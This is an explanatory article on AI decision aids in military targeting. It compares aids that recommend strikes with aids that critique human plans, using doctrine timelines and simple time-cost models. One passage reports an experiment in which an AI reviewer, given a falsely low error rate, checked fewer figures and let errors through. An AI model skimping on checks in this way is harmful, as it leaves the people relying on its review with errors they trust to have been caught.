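# Time costs of critiquing decision aids in fast military targeting

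## Two ways for a decision aid to help with targeting

Military targeting means choosing what to strike and matching each target to a weapon or another response. Officers, intelligence analysts and lawyers do this together, under rules about whom and what they may attack, and often under time pressure. A decision aid is software that helps them choose, and it can do so in two ways. A *recommending aid* produces a solution, such as a target or a strike plan, for a human to accept, change or reject. A *critiquing aid* takes the human's own solution and points out errors, omissions or risks in it.

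The two designs differ in who goes first. With a critiquing aid, the human has to plan before the machine contributes anything. This takes time, and some targets stay within reach for only minutes, but the human already has a view of the problem when the machine's output arrives. Research on AI-assisted decisions has mostly followed the recommending pattern. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a dominant line of work in which a model makes a prediction, the software turns it into a recommendation, and the user evaluates the recommendation and accepts or rejects it. Designers often add an explanation or a measure of uncertainty to help the user judge the recommendation.

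### One strike through both designs

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways on military uses of such software, describes an imaginary strike planned with an aid that makes recommendations. Analysts ask the system to find and rank targets in their area. The software combines intercepted calls between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles and social media posts from civilians who have noticed military movement. It then lists the targets in ranked order, each with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs available aircraft with munitions. New intelligence then shows the target is about to move. The analyst asks for options that use only forces already on the scene, and the system returns a revised plan with a warning that the available munition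 has a larger blast radius. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to civilians.

The humans in this sketch make a real decision at the end, but they choose among options that the software has already selected and framed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that human judgement narrows during this selection and framing, before anyone is asked to approve anything.

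The US Defense Department's Maven Smart System works similarly. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box on the user's screen. The user selects one and compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can propose and rank these options, and the user orders the strike from the same screen. *Special Report* (Rozouvan, 2026), an article for the defence publisher Janes, describes a case with even less human involvement, in which a pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. That account is based on conversations with Palantir, the company behind the software, whose UK defence lead added that each military decides how far to automate.

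CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps in 2023 and 2024, in which a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell of more than two thousand people from the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison as quoted does not include an error rate or the time people spent checking the system's proposals.

In the same strike with a critiquing aid, the officer sees the intercepts and the images but no ranked list. The officer decides that the hidden vehicles are the target, picks an aircraft and a munition, sets a time and enters the plan. The software compares the plan with its data and rules only after the officer has entered it. It might find that the blast would reach a clinic on the no-strike list, the register of places that forces may not attack, and that the aircraft lacks the fuel to wait if the vehicles are late. The officer can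 choose a smaller munition and another aircraft, or can reject a criticism and keep that part of the plan. When the vehicles start to move, the officer has to rework the plan, and the software checks the new version. Every draft takes the officer time, even if it needs no correction.

### How a critic works

The engineering literature calls a program of this kind a critic, a term that dates from work on medical software in the 1980s. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) surveyed the field for Canada's defence research agency, as groundwork for a system that would critique military courses of action. A course of action is a worked-out option for carrying out a task, such as which aircraft and weapon strike which target and when. An ordinary expert system takes a description of the problem and returns a solution, whereas a critic also takes the user's solution, partial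 or final, and returns comments on it. To do this, it needs a model of how an expert performs the task, a model of the errors to look for, and ways to detect those errors and tell the user about them.

A spelling checker is an everyday example of a critic. Silverman and Wenig (1993), in *Engineering expert critics for cooperative systems*, point out that it cannot write a memo but is still useful to someone who can. They consider critics ideal when users can produce their own solutions to a recurring problem but make mistakes that machines are good at catching. They also distinguish errors where an expert overlooks a known fact or step, which a reminder can fix, from errors where the expert never learned it and the critic has to teach it on the spot. For example, an officer who forgets to check the no-strike list needs only one line of text, but one who has never heard of a new restriction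 needs an explanation, which takes longer to read.

A critic can evaluate a solution in two ways. One is *differential* critiquing, in which the program works out its own solution, compares it with the user's and reports the differences. Silverman and Wenig describe a component that first decides whether a difference is worth bothering the user about. In the strike above, a differential critic would compute its own pairing of aircraft and munition and report that it had chosen a smaller bomb. The method has problems where several good solutions exist, and Irandoust gives military work as an example of such a field. If the officer's plan and the machine's plan differ fundamentally, the critic can show that its own plan scores well but cannot explain what is wrong with the officer's. It may also draw users towards the machine's solution. Because a differential critic contains a recommending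 aid, any fault in the aid's solution will carry over into the criticism.

In *analytical* critiquing, the program tests the user's plan against constraints and known kinds of fault, so it needs no rival solution. It can check whether the target is on a prohibited list, whether the aircraft can reach it, and whether the estimated harm to civilians exceeds the permitted level. One of Irandoust's examples is JANUS, a kitchen-design program whose rules catch bad spatial arrangements of sinks, stoves and the like but are not claimed to find every flaw. The same limit would apply to a strike plan. If the program makes no comment, the plan has passed the program's rules but could still contain a danger that nobody wrote a rule for.

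The designers of a decision aid must also decide when its criticism appears. A *passive* critic waits until the user asks for it, while an *active* critic monitors the work and comments without being asked. Criticism can come all at once after the user has finished, or incrementally during the work. Each option adds time. Irandoust reports a study in which designers called on a passive critic too late, when mistakes had already become hard to fix. Active critics catch an error while the user still remembers how it arose, but professional designers found that the interruptions could break their concentration at the wrong moment. One compromise is to interrupt only when a choice looks poor and later choices are likely to depend on it. In planning a strike, the aid would warn immediately about a wrong target location, because the aircraft, weapon and timing all depend on it, but a warning about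 a doubtful fuse setting could wait until the plan was complete.

Fast operations make it harder to time a critique. Irandoust quotes Silverman's observation that command and control is continuous and that operators never announce when they move from one problem to the next, so the critic has to infer this from a stream of inputs. Comparing written courses of action is easier to support because the critic has a definite product to examine.

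### Why accept a slower aid

The classic argument against handing people a finished solution comes from Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985). Woods considered a hypothetical computer consultant that gathers data through its user and offers a solution, which the user can only accept or override. This leaves the user responsible for the outcome but with little practical authority. Woods feared that some users would come to find reasons to reject every solution, while others would never override the machine because the consequences of doing so wrongly were too serious. Never overriding is a form of what researchers call overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong and the human could have known it.

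Woods also asked how a person can tell a good machine solution from a bad one. One plausible method is to work out an answer independently and compare the two. An officer who did this with a recommending aid would spend much of the time that the recommendation should have saved. Woods also noted that the human and the machine would then be doing the same job, and that it is an open question whether this duplication is more reliable than giving them different jobs. The same doubt applies to differential critics, but less to analytical critics, which only check the human's plan.

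The early evidence came from medicine. Doctors who used ONCOCIN, a program that suggested treatments, complained most often about having to override it. Irandoust recounts that its designers then had the doctor propose a treatment first, and the program commented only on significant differences. Irandoust also reports a study by Guerlain and colleagues that directly compared the two approaches among people who identify antibodies in blood. One version of the software did part of the task for the user, and the other critiqued the user's work. Where the program's knowledge was adequate, the two groups' errors did not differ significantly. In a case that the program was not competent to handle, misdiagnoses rose by 29% among users of the version that did part of the task for them. One difficult case is weak evidence, but it is relevant to weapons, where the danger lies in situations that the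 software's builders did not foresee.

A critic can also be useful with limited knowledge. An expert system needs a full statement of the problem and all the relevant background, but a critic can check just the parts of a problem its knowledge covers. HYDRA, another kitchen-design critic, had 24 rules and still helped both amateur and professional designers. In a simulation by Kuilboer and colleagues, human reviewers commenting on general practitioners' work often lacked information and asked for more 90 times over 87 patient visits. When the doctors supplied many of the missing facts, 74% of the comments stayed the same. However, Irandoust warns that software may not extrapolate from partial knowledge as well as people do.

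Irandoust counts medical diagnosis among the fields where partial knowledge is of little use, and concludes that critics suit vague or complex work as long as people solve it by satisfying constraints. Targeting includes both kinds of task. Matching a munition to a target within limits on range, fuel and civilian harm is a constraint problem. Deciding whether vehicles under trees belong to the enemy is closer to diagnosis, and a critic with a few dozen rules would probably help less there.

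The case for letting the human go first also has weaknesses. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of experts making time-critical medical decisions, found that a synthesis of the patient's information together with a recommendation improved decisions compared with no AI support, but the synthesis alone had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. The study's explanation is that people under time pressure look for evidence that fits their first judgement, and a conflicting recommendation forces them to consider another. A critic can do this too, but only after the human has committed to a plan. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) compared the two roles more directly, using large language models. Feedback on people's own reasoning made them more reflective and helped them achieve better outcomes, while suggestions took less effort to use and seemed to give people new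 ideas.

How much slower the human-first order is depends on the human. The psychologist Gary Klein found that experienced people under time pressure tend to size up the situation, come up with one workable option and imagine carrying it out. If targeting officers work like this, they already have much of the plan that a critic needs in mind before they enter it, and a good part of the extra time is spent entering it.

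### The vocabulary of targeting

*Deliberate targeting* handles targets that a staff finds, identifies and studies early enough to schedule a strike. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the schedule is an air tasking order, which assigns aircraft and other forces to missions for a set period. Some missions have a specific target from the start, while others are on call, with a prepared method for dealing with a target if it appears. Deliberate targeting can therefore cover mobile targets as well as buildings and bridges.

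*Dynamic targeting* handles targets identified too late to be scheduled, along with planned targets whose circumstances have changed. The staff follows essentially the same steps as in deliberate targeting, but in less time. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges that planners may therefore give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, and may divert an aircraft whose munitions are not the best ones for the job.

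A *time-sensitive target* is one that commanders want struck at once, because it threatens friendly forces or because it is valuable and likely to disappear. Such a target can fall under either kind of targeting. Air Force doctrine gives the example of a bridge that ground commanders want destroyed at a particular moment to trap an enemy force. Planners can schedule that strike in advance, but if the enemy moves faster than expected, the bridge needs an immediate response.

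The *kill chain* is the sequence of steps from finding a target to judging the result of the strike: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Sensors detect something (find), analysts establish what it is and exactly where it is (fix), and sensors keep it in view (track). In the "target" step, staff check the proposed strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the estimated harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. A crew or operator then carries out the attack (engage), and staff work out whether it had the intended effect (assess). The "target" step can be the longest because of these requirements, although staff can often do parts of it during other steps. A recommending aid such as Maven can contribute from the first detection onwards, whereas a critiquing aid of the kind described above is used mainly in the "target" step, once there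 is a plan to examine.

Anyone choosing between the designs therefore needs to know whether critiquing can work against a target that appears without warning, or only in deliberate targeting, where the staff has time to write its own plan. They also need to know whether a recommending aid is still faster after people have checked its output and fixed its errors.

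## How much time targeting allows

US air forces follow a new air tasking order every day. The U.S. Air Force says an order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to build and 24 hours to carry out, so staff normally have about five in progress at once. While crews fly today's order, staff write up tomorrow's, choose targets and weapons for the day after, and discuss objectives for the day after that. Meanwhile, analysts assess the results of an earlier order.

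The air timetable supports a broader process, the joint targeting cycle, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides into six phases. First, the commander sets objectives and gives guidance. Staff then develop and rank targets and work out which weapons or other means would have the intended effect. In the fourth phase, the commander decides what to strike and staff assign forces to it. Units then plan and carry out their missions, and staff assess the results. The phases can overlap and the cycle has no fixed length, so staff can adjust it to the time they have. The air tasking cycle is less flexible because the rest of the force plans around the order and needs it on time.

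### Where people already write a plan

A critiquing aid needs a document written by people to critique, and the scheduled cycle produces several. The joint manual includes a notional 72-hour timeline for an air tasking order, which starts with the air commander's guidance. The land, sea and other components then submit lists of targets, and the air commander's staff merge them into one draft list in order of priority. The joint force commander can approve, change or reject the draft. Planners next build a master air attack plan, which matches aircraft and weapons to the targets, and brief it to the air commander. Once the air commander approves the plan, the planners turn it into the tasking order.

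A critic could read any of these documents and flag, for example, a nominated target whose intelligence is out of date or strikes in the attack plan that interfere with each other. Staff also keep a file on each target, with a summary of the intelligence, several weapon options in order of effectiveness, an estimate of collateral damage for each weapon, and the chance that it reaches the target.

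Some of that file comes from software. Approved programs already calculate suitable pairings of weapons and aircraft, so the scheduled cycle has long included a modest aid that makes recommendations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn staff not to rely on automation for targeting expertise, and they rule out using casualty estimates alone to decide on a strike that endangers civilians.

Another opportunity comes after the order goes out, when each unit plans its own missions in detail. The headquarters staff will have matched weapons to targets using standard performance figures, but the unit may have newer or more specific ones. An analytical critic, which tests a plan against constraints, could point out where the two sets of figures differ.

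A critic has even more to read when a staff plans a whole operation. The Joint Targeting School (2017), which trains US targeting staff, teaches that a staff usually writes no more than three courses of action. The staff then wargames each one, working through friendly actions, enemy reactions and counteractions, before comparing them and briefing the commander. In effect, officers already critique their own plans at this stage, so software would join an existing step.

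In all these places people write the plan anyway, so a critiquing aid adds only the time to read its comments and act on them. Even so, a planner who withdraws a nomination late in the cycle to fix it may miss the order and have to wait for the next one. But an hour spent on criticism makes little difference when other delays are far longer, as in the 1999 Kosovo war. More than a dozen nations had a vote on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days per target, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003).

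### What staff decide in the six dynamic steps

When a target turns up too late for the tasking order, staff take it through the kill chain. In the *find* step, they decide how to handle a new detection. They may recognise it as a target they have already planned to strike, or decide that it is new and needs immediate action. They can also pass it to the deliberate planners, keep looking, or discard it, sometimes by adding it to the no-strike list.

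In the *fix* step, staff identify and locate the target and estimate its "window of vulnerability", meaning how long it will remain open to attack. This estimate is the closest thing in the doctrine to a stated deadline, and staff usually have it before they choose how to strike. In principle, they could use it to decide for each target whether an officer has time to plan first.

During the *track* step, sensor operators update the estimate of the window. If they lose the target, they probably have to repeat the fix step and perhaps the find step. Taking extra time to check is therefore much safer when a sensor can stay on the target.

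In the *target* step, after checking the target against the law and the commander's criteria, staff draw up options and recommend one. Someone with the authority then selects an option and approves the strike. The recommended option is a small human plan, and a critic could examine it before approval. Air Force planning trials have since timed how long people need to write such a plan.

During the *engage* step, identity checks continue in case the situation changes. In the *assess* step, staff may authorise another attack if the weapon has clearly missed.

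Targets from the deliberate cycle also go through these steps, but staff mainly confirm earlier decisions about them and sometimes change or cancel those decisions. An officer may have written the plan days earlier, so a critic needs to examine only how the current situation differs from the plan.

### How long the steps have taken

The most detailed timings come from *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results* (Newman, Sokoly and colleagues, 2005), a process study for the US Air Force. Its computer model of the work in an air operations centre drew on official procedures, site visits and interviews with veterans of Afghanistan and Iraq. In the model, staff took an average of 19.56 minutes (range 8.12 to 29.40) to process a nomination, develop a strike, approve it and release the orders.

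Those figures come from a simulation. The team had recently obtained combat records from Iraq but had not yet put them into the model. The figures also leave out the time needed to find the target and fly to it.

Part of the modelled time is waiting. For individual work stations, Newman and colleagues separated the minutes a task waited in a queue from the minutes someone worked on it. They also warned that a tool can speed up one part of the process but move the bottleneck to another. A recommending aid would do this if it proposed strikes faster than officers could check them.

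Communicating can take as long as thinking. Major General Daniel Leaf, an Air Force requirements director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine about two training flights with similar scenarios. British Harrier pilots followed spoken directions from one landmark to the next and took about 10 minutes to find the target. F-16 pilots who received the location and a description over a basic data link took less than a minute. One officer's account of two flights is weak evidence for the size of the gain, but it does show how a force could save several minutes without giving less thought to whether the target is the right one. An officer could use some of that time to make their own plan.

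Distance also limits how quickly a target can be struck. Leaf pointed out that no data link will produce a nine-minute kill chain if the aircraft is 20 minutes away. But staff can use the flight time for checking, since doctrine allows them to work on several steps in parallel. A warning about the target's location or the direction of attack could still change the strike, though one about the size of the bomb might come too late because the aircraft has already left with its load.

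### How much "dynamic" covers

The term "dynamic" is a poor guide to how many minutes are left. Newman and colleagues define a dynamic target as one important enough to strike within the current tasking period, which normally lasts a day. An enemy headquarters that staff identify in the morning and want to hit by evening could qualify. An officer would then have time to write a plan, run it through a critic and revise it more than once.

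Other dynamic targets are mobile but remain under observation. Leaf valued drones because they could stay overhead when a target hid and watch until it came out. While a vehicle is in a shed, staff may have hours to prepare, then a few minutes to strike when it emerges. If they write and check their plan during the wait, they need only confirm the final details when the vehicle appears.

Targets such as a missile launcher about to move allow the least time. The U.S. Air Force says staff may have to complete targeting "in minutes" and advises them to do the steps simultaneously where possible. Even a short delay while an officer enters a plan could mean losing the chance to strike such a target.

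Staff plan for *on-call* targets in advance but usually strike them through the dynamic steps. The Air Force gives the example of a building that analysts watch and that becomes a target only when an important person or piece of equipment arrives. It also acknowledges that people use "time-sensitive" for high-priority targets that are not urgent, such as a higher headquarters, and warns that this can distort decisions about whether and how to strike.

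The Joint Chiefs of Staff treat timing as the main difference between deliberate and dynamic targeting, but Mark Odom, a retired US Army brigadier general, argues in *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* that neither joint nor Army doctrine separates the two clearly. He asks whether targeting still counts as deliberate if staff have planned a strike on a particular target, but a different sensor finds it several kilometres from where they expected it.

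His question matters because, in the exercises he has seen, US Army divisions work through a 96-hour targeting cycle, then all set the deliberate plan aside on the day and strike targets as they find them. A critic could examine every line of such a plan without influencing the strikes. Odom adds that divisions do not record the results of the two processes separately, so they cannot tell which works better.

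Figures from the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggest a much smaller role for dynamic targeting than Odom's account does. Newman and colleagues cite a US Air Force count of 156 missions against time-sensitive targets and 686 against other dynamic targets, in a campaign with some 30,000 target nominations. That is roughly three missions per hundred nominations, although missions and nominations are different units. The difference is probably partly due to the setting, since the figures cover a whole air campaign and Odom describes army divisions in exercises. Even so, given Odom's account, we shouldn't assume from the 2003 figures that fast targeting will stay rare.

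### Deadlines from the target and tempo from the force

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and then drove away. American pilots could not strike the launchers in time because finding one took longer than its crew needed to fire and leave. This was an *imposed deadline*, one set by the target's behaviour. The delay lay in the search, so choosing aircraft and weapons faster would not have solved the problem by itself.

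Forces also set their own pace, or *chosen tempo*, for example by requiring a number of targets per day or aiming for a faster kill chain. If an officer takes ten extra minutes over a target that will still be there tomorrow, the force may strike fewer targets that day, but it can still strike this one. Unlike an imposed deadline, which can make slower checking impossible, a chosen tempo lets commanders weigh the delay against the errors that checking might prevent.

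Official labels do not separate the two. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *The Joint Targeting Process and Procedures for Targeting Time-Critical Targets* (1997), an older manual for all the US services, gives mobile rocket launchers as an example of time-critical targets because they move and hide. It also includes a bridge much like the one in the Air Force's example. The bridge cannot move, so its urgency comes from the commander's plan, at least until enemy troops approach it. Under the manual, a passing enemy command vehicle is time-critical only if the commander has given such vehicles high priority, although it will disappear just as quickly either way.

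A quota sets the average time per target. A team that has to clear six targets an hour has an average of ten minutes for each. At twelve an hour it has five, even if every target is a building that can't move. Journalists have reported reviews of a few seconds per target in recent wars. Those would also count as chosen tempo, unless the target was about to move or fire.

Commanders can sometimes keep the checking by adding staff. Odom notes that the field artillery intelligence officer, who passes targets on for attack, can handle only a limited number per hour, and suggests adding more of these officers. He also suggests that a division relying on dynamic targeting should form two, three or four analysis teams. This option is limited because most divisions can form only one team for round-the-clock work without outside help.

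The best-known speed goal dates from about 2000, when General John Jumper, then head of the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, called for strikes on emerging targets in "single-digit minutes". In Newman and colleagues' model, the process averages about twice that long before adding any flight time. Even the fastest case leaves less than two minutes for the attack itself. A staff trying to meet the goal would have a strong incentive to remove any step in which an officer plans first.

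More recent policy also calls for speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy as seeking "fast, precise and resilient kill chains". The 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around current AI. Neither phrase sets a time limit or specifies which step to shorten. A force could pursue both aims by speeding up search and communications while keeping time for an officer's judgement.

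There is a serious military case for choosing to act quickly even when no emergency requires it. Staff can only estimate how long a target will stay, and each extra minute adds to the risk of losing it. In the Gulf War and later conflicts, enemies learned to hide their forces or keep them moving, so a force that can act quickly only in obvious emergencies may recognise an emergency too late. A launcher that escapes may fire on friendly troops. The U.S. Air Force tells commanders to weigh such losses against the dangers of haste, which include harm to civilians, friendly fire, breaches of the law of war and attacks with unsuitable weapons.

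The case for speed is stronger when there are many targets. Odom expects a war against Russia or China to involve many more of them, and a slow process could leave dangerous targets waiting behind others. If twenty launchers appear together and a force can process only a limited number per hour, it may reach the last ones too late. But Odom also thinks such a war would demand more deliberate targeting, partly because munitions would be scarce. A force with few missiles has good reason to check each target before firing.

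Critics doubt that rapid approval amounts to control. At a congressional hearing in September 2026 that Oliverio covered, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She questioned whether a person supervising several systems could notice a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. As reported, she did not separate time saved on search and communication from time taken away from judgement, though only the loss of time for judgement directly weakens the human check.

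### Planning before the target appears

Even when a target will be visible for only minutes, people can do much of the planning beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise completing as much coordination and decision-making as possible in advance. Officers can decide which launchers matter most, which aircraft will stand by, what risk to civilians they will accept and who may approve a strike. A critic could test these decisions days before a launcher appears. Rehearsal also helps. Veterans of the Afghanistan and Iraq operations told Newman and colleagues that live-flying exercises and procedural drills had done the most to improve command and control between the two campaigns.

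Planners cannot know in advance where the launcher will be or who will be near it. Somebody still has to check both at the time, along with any late change to the plan. Advance planning leaves the officer less to do in the final minutes, but the remaining checks include some where a mistake would do the most harm.

The table groups targeting work by the time available. The boundaries are approximate. The measured or modelled durations date from 2005 or earlier, so newer software and data links may have shortened some of the work.

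| Time available | Typical targeting work | What usually sets the limit | What a critic could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Last identity check before an attack; a pilot with a data link finding the target (under a minute in one training flight) | A target about to move or fire, or a quota | Mostly plans and rules from before the target appeared |
| Minutes | Strike on a launcher about to leave; fastest modelled staff process (8.12 minutes) | The target's movement, or a goal such as "single-digit minutes" | A prepared plan plus late changes; sometimes a short new option |
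| Tens of minutes | Average and slowest modelled staff processes (19.56 and 29.40 minutes); flight by a distant aircraft | Staff work and distance, if the target stays in view | The option that staff put forward, partly while the aircraft is in the air |
| Hours | Watching a hidden target; preparing a strike within the 24-hour tasking period | The target's next move, or the end of the tasking period | A full strike plan, with time for revision |
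| Days | Building an air tasking order (72 to 96 hours); coalition approval (an average of 14 days per target in Kosovo) | The planning timetable and political approval | Nominations, priority lists, courses of action and attack plans |

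## A time model for the two designs

Adding up the time for each step in the two designs shows roughly whether critiquing fits into a given window and how much of a recommending aid's speed advantage remains after checking and repair. The formulas below are this reference's own simplification. They give averages for one plan at a time and treat every plan as either sound or faulty.

### Adding up the minutes

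A recommending aid takes *m* minutes to generate a plan, and the officer takes *v* minutes to check it. A share *p* of the machine's plans are faulty. The officer notices a share *d* of those faults, and each one takes *r* minutes to repair. The officer therefore has to make a repair in *p* × *d* of all cases, and the average time is:

T = m + v + p·d·r

If the officer misses a fault, the force acts on a faulty plan. The share of plans for which this happens is the residual error, p(1 − d).

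With a critiquing aid, the officer takes *h* minutes to write a plan and *k* minutes to read the criticism. A share *q* of the officer's plans are faulty, the critic detects a share *s* of those faults, and each revision takes *u* minutes:

T = h + k + q·s·u

Here the residual error is q(1 − s).

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses almost the same sum as the recommending formula, plus the minutes a worker spends instructing the machine, to study how much time AI saves in office work. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, also add up the costs of execution, checking, and redoing work when the worker finds an error. The critiquing formula adds up the same things with the roles of human and machine swapped.

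### One strike in minutes

Suppose an officer needs 6 minutes to plan a strike and 0.5 minutes to read the criticism. 30% of the officer's plans are faulty, the critic finds 70% of those faults, and a revision takes 2 minutes. The recommending aid produces a plan in 0.1 minutes, 20% of its plans are faulty, and a repair takes 3 minutes. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

| Design | Calculation | Minutes | Residual error |
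|---|---|---|---|
| Critiquing | 6 + 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 2 | 6.9 | 9% |
| Recommending, 20-second glance (officer notices 10% of faults) | 0.1 + 0.33 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Recommending, 90-second check (50%) | 0.1 + 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Recommending, officer redoes the plan as a check (90%) | 0.1 + 6 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 3 | 6.6 | 2% |

The machine writes a plan sixty times faster than the officer, but once a 90-second check is included, the recommending aid is only 3.6 times faster than the critiquing aid. A faster machine would hardly help, because generating the plan already takes only six seconds. According to Lijo, the speed-up can never exceed the unaided time divided by the time for generating and checking.

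Office work shows the same effect. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. GPT-5 finished its attempts 90 times faster than the experts, but the gain fell to between 1.12 and 1.39 times after including the time to review attempts and redo rejected work. Lijo points out that this calculation assumes an expert redoes every rejected attempt from scratch. If repairs took no time, the gain could reach 3.6 times. Newer models fail less often, but even a perfect one could not raise the gain much above 3.6 times unless experts also reviewed its work faster.

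The critiquing design does worse in the bottom row of the table. The officer who redoes the plan takes about the same time but has a residual error of 2% instead of 9%. Huang and colleagues note that early checks catch the obvious errors, while deeper ones need more work, such as independent recomputation. But the 2% assumes that the officer redoes the plan without relying on the machine's version. An officer who has already seen the recommendation may repeat its mistake, so *d* could be well below 0.9.

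### Break-even checking time

The break-even checking time is the value of *v* at which the two designs are equally fast. Setting the two formulas equal and solving for *v* gives:

v* = h + k + q·s·u − m − p·d·r

In the example, this is 6.5 minutes if the officer notices half the machine's faults and 6.3 minutes if the officer notices 90% of them, because more detected faults mean more repairs. For a comparison with an officer who plans without any aid, the critic's terms drop out:

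v* = h − m − p·d·r

That gives 5.6 and 5.4 minutes. An officer who spends six minutes redoing the machine's plan is therefore slower than one who plans alone, but the residual error is 2% rather than 30%.

A recommending aid can easily beat the break-even time if nobody checks its output properly, so it is fairer to compare the designs at the same residual error. To match critiquing's 9%, the officer has to notice 55% of the machine's faults. How long this takes depends on how quickly checking turns up faults. Lijo borrows a formula from search theory:

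d = 1 − e^(−v/κ)

Here κ is the average time a checker needs to find a fault when there is one. Each extra minute of checking finds fewer faults than the one before. The three levels of checking in the table roughly follow this curve if κ is about 2.2 minutes. On that curve, a checker needs 1.7 minutes to notice 55% of the faults, and the whole process takes 2.2 minutes, compared with 6.9 for critiquing.

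On these numbers, the recommending aid is about three times faster at equal error. It would lose that lead only if κ rose to about eight minutes, which is longer than the officer needs to write a plan. κ could rise that far if the fault is not visible in the plan itself, for example if the software has misread an image and the officer has to request new intelligence to discover the error. Sometimes no amount of checking is enough, so *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) includes in its model a share of errors that review never removes. If that share is large, the officer may never reach 55%.

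Lijo also compares designs that differ in both speed and error by dividing the minutes saved by the number of extra errors. In the example, the 20-second glance saves 6.4 minutes per plan compared with critiquing, but lets through nine more faults per hundred plans. The glance is worthwhile only if a missed fault takes less than about 71 minutes to fix. The 90-second check lets through one more fault per hundred than critiquing, so its limit is about 500 minutes. The method works for a wasted flight or a wrong fuse setting, but not for a strike on the wrong house, which cannot be undone.

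How long an officer spends checking will depend partly on how reliable the officer thinks the machine is. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer instead of people. The reviewer could look up nine figures in each financial brief, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong one. When told the error rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate. Judged by time alone, it did better with the false rate, but it left wrong figures in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

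### What the formulas leave out

Officers sometimes raise false alarms by objecting to a sound plan. An officer who checks by planning independently will produce a faulty plan three times in ten, and it will usually disagree with the machine's. If each such disagreement over a sound machine plan takes 3 minutes to settle, it adds 0.8 × 0.3 × 3, or about 0.7 minutes, to the average time for redoing the plan. That brings the average to 7.4 minutes, which is slower than critiquing. Critics raise false alarms too. Irandoust notes that a differential critic may object to a plan that is acceptable but not optimal, and the officer has to read each warning before dismissing it.

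In Huang and colleagues' model, a worker who redoes faulty work succeeds only as often as on any other task. If repairs and revisions in the example failed 30% of the time, the residual error would rise from 10% to 13% for the 90-second check and from 9% to 15% for critiquing. That failure rate is probably too pessimistic for small changes such as choosing a lighter bomb.

Recommending aids often return a ranked list of options. If the officer spends 90 seconds checking each of three options, the total time rises from 1.9 to 4.9 minutes. Checking only the top option avoids the delay but requires the officer to trust the ranking.

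*Queues.* The formulas assume that the officer is free when a plan arrives. At six seconds per plan, the machine can produce 600 plans an hour. The officer spends an average of 1.8 minutes on each, including repairs, so can handle 33 an hour. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, gives the general condition that the number of outputs multiplied by the review time for each must not exceed the reviewers' available time. Beyond that point, reviewers leave some outputs unreviewed or review each less thoroughly, and they detect fewer errors.

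Delays build up well before the limit. Bartolucci and Vivo use a standard queueing formula in which waiting time depends on how busy the reviewer is and how much the jobs vary in length. In the example, this gives an average wait of just under a minute if 15 plans arrive at random each hour and about ten minutes if 30 do, although the officer still spends only 1.8 minutes on each plan. A mobile target could be gone by then. Bartolucci and Vivo also find that busy reviewers have a rational reason to check less, since every minute spent on one item holds up the rest. Detection may therefore fall when the most targets are waiting. Critiquing would cause the same problem at a lower arrival rate, because at 6.9 minutes per plan one officer can handle only eight or nine an hour.

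*Errors found after the strike.* The formulas include repair time only for faults that someone notices before the strike. Bartolucci and Vivo also count missed errors, because many of them cause extra work later. If each missed fault adds 20 minutes of work to strike the same target again, the average is 4.1 minutes for the 20-second glance and 3.9 for the 90-second check, so the glance no longer saves time.

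### When reflection is worth its delay

Officers don't have to check every target equally thoroughly. Marvin Cohen and Jared Freeman, who studied how officers make decisions under time pressure, developed a "quick test" for when to stop and think. It is part of their *recognition/metacognition model*, in which experienced people first recognise a situation and a fitting response. They then use the test to decide whether it is worth looking for gaps, conflicting evidence and doubtful assumptions, and trying to resolve them.

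Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998), in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*, write that an officer should probably act immediately unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and the case is unfamiliar or problematic. Cohen, Freeman and colleagues (1996), in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, apply the same conditions to deciding when to stop. They describe a planner who expects an attack in the south because the enemy has had success there and has good roads and supplies. The planner stops at this assessment if time is short or a wrong guess would do little harm, but starts to question it if there is time and the stakes are high.

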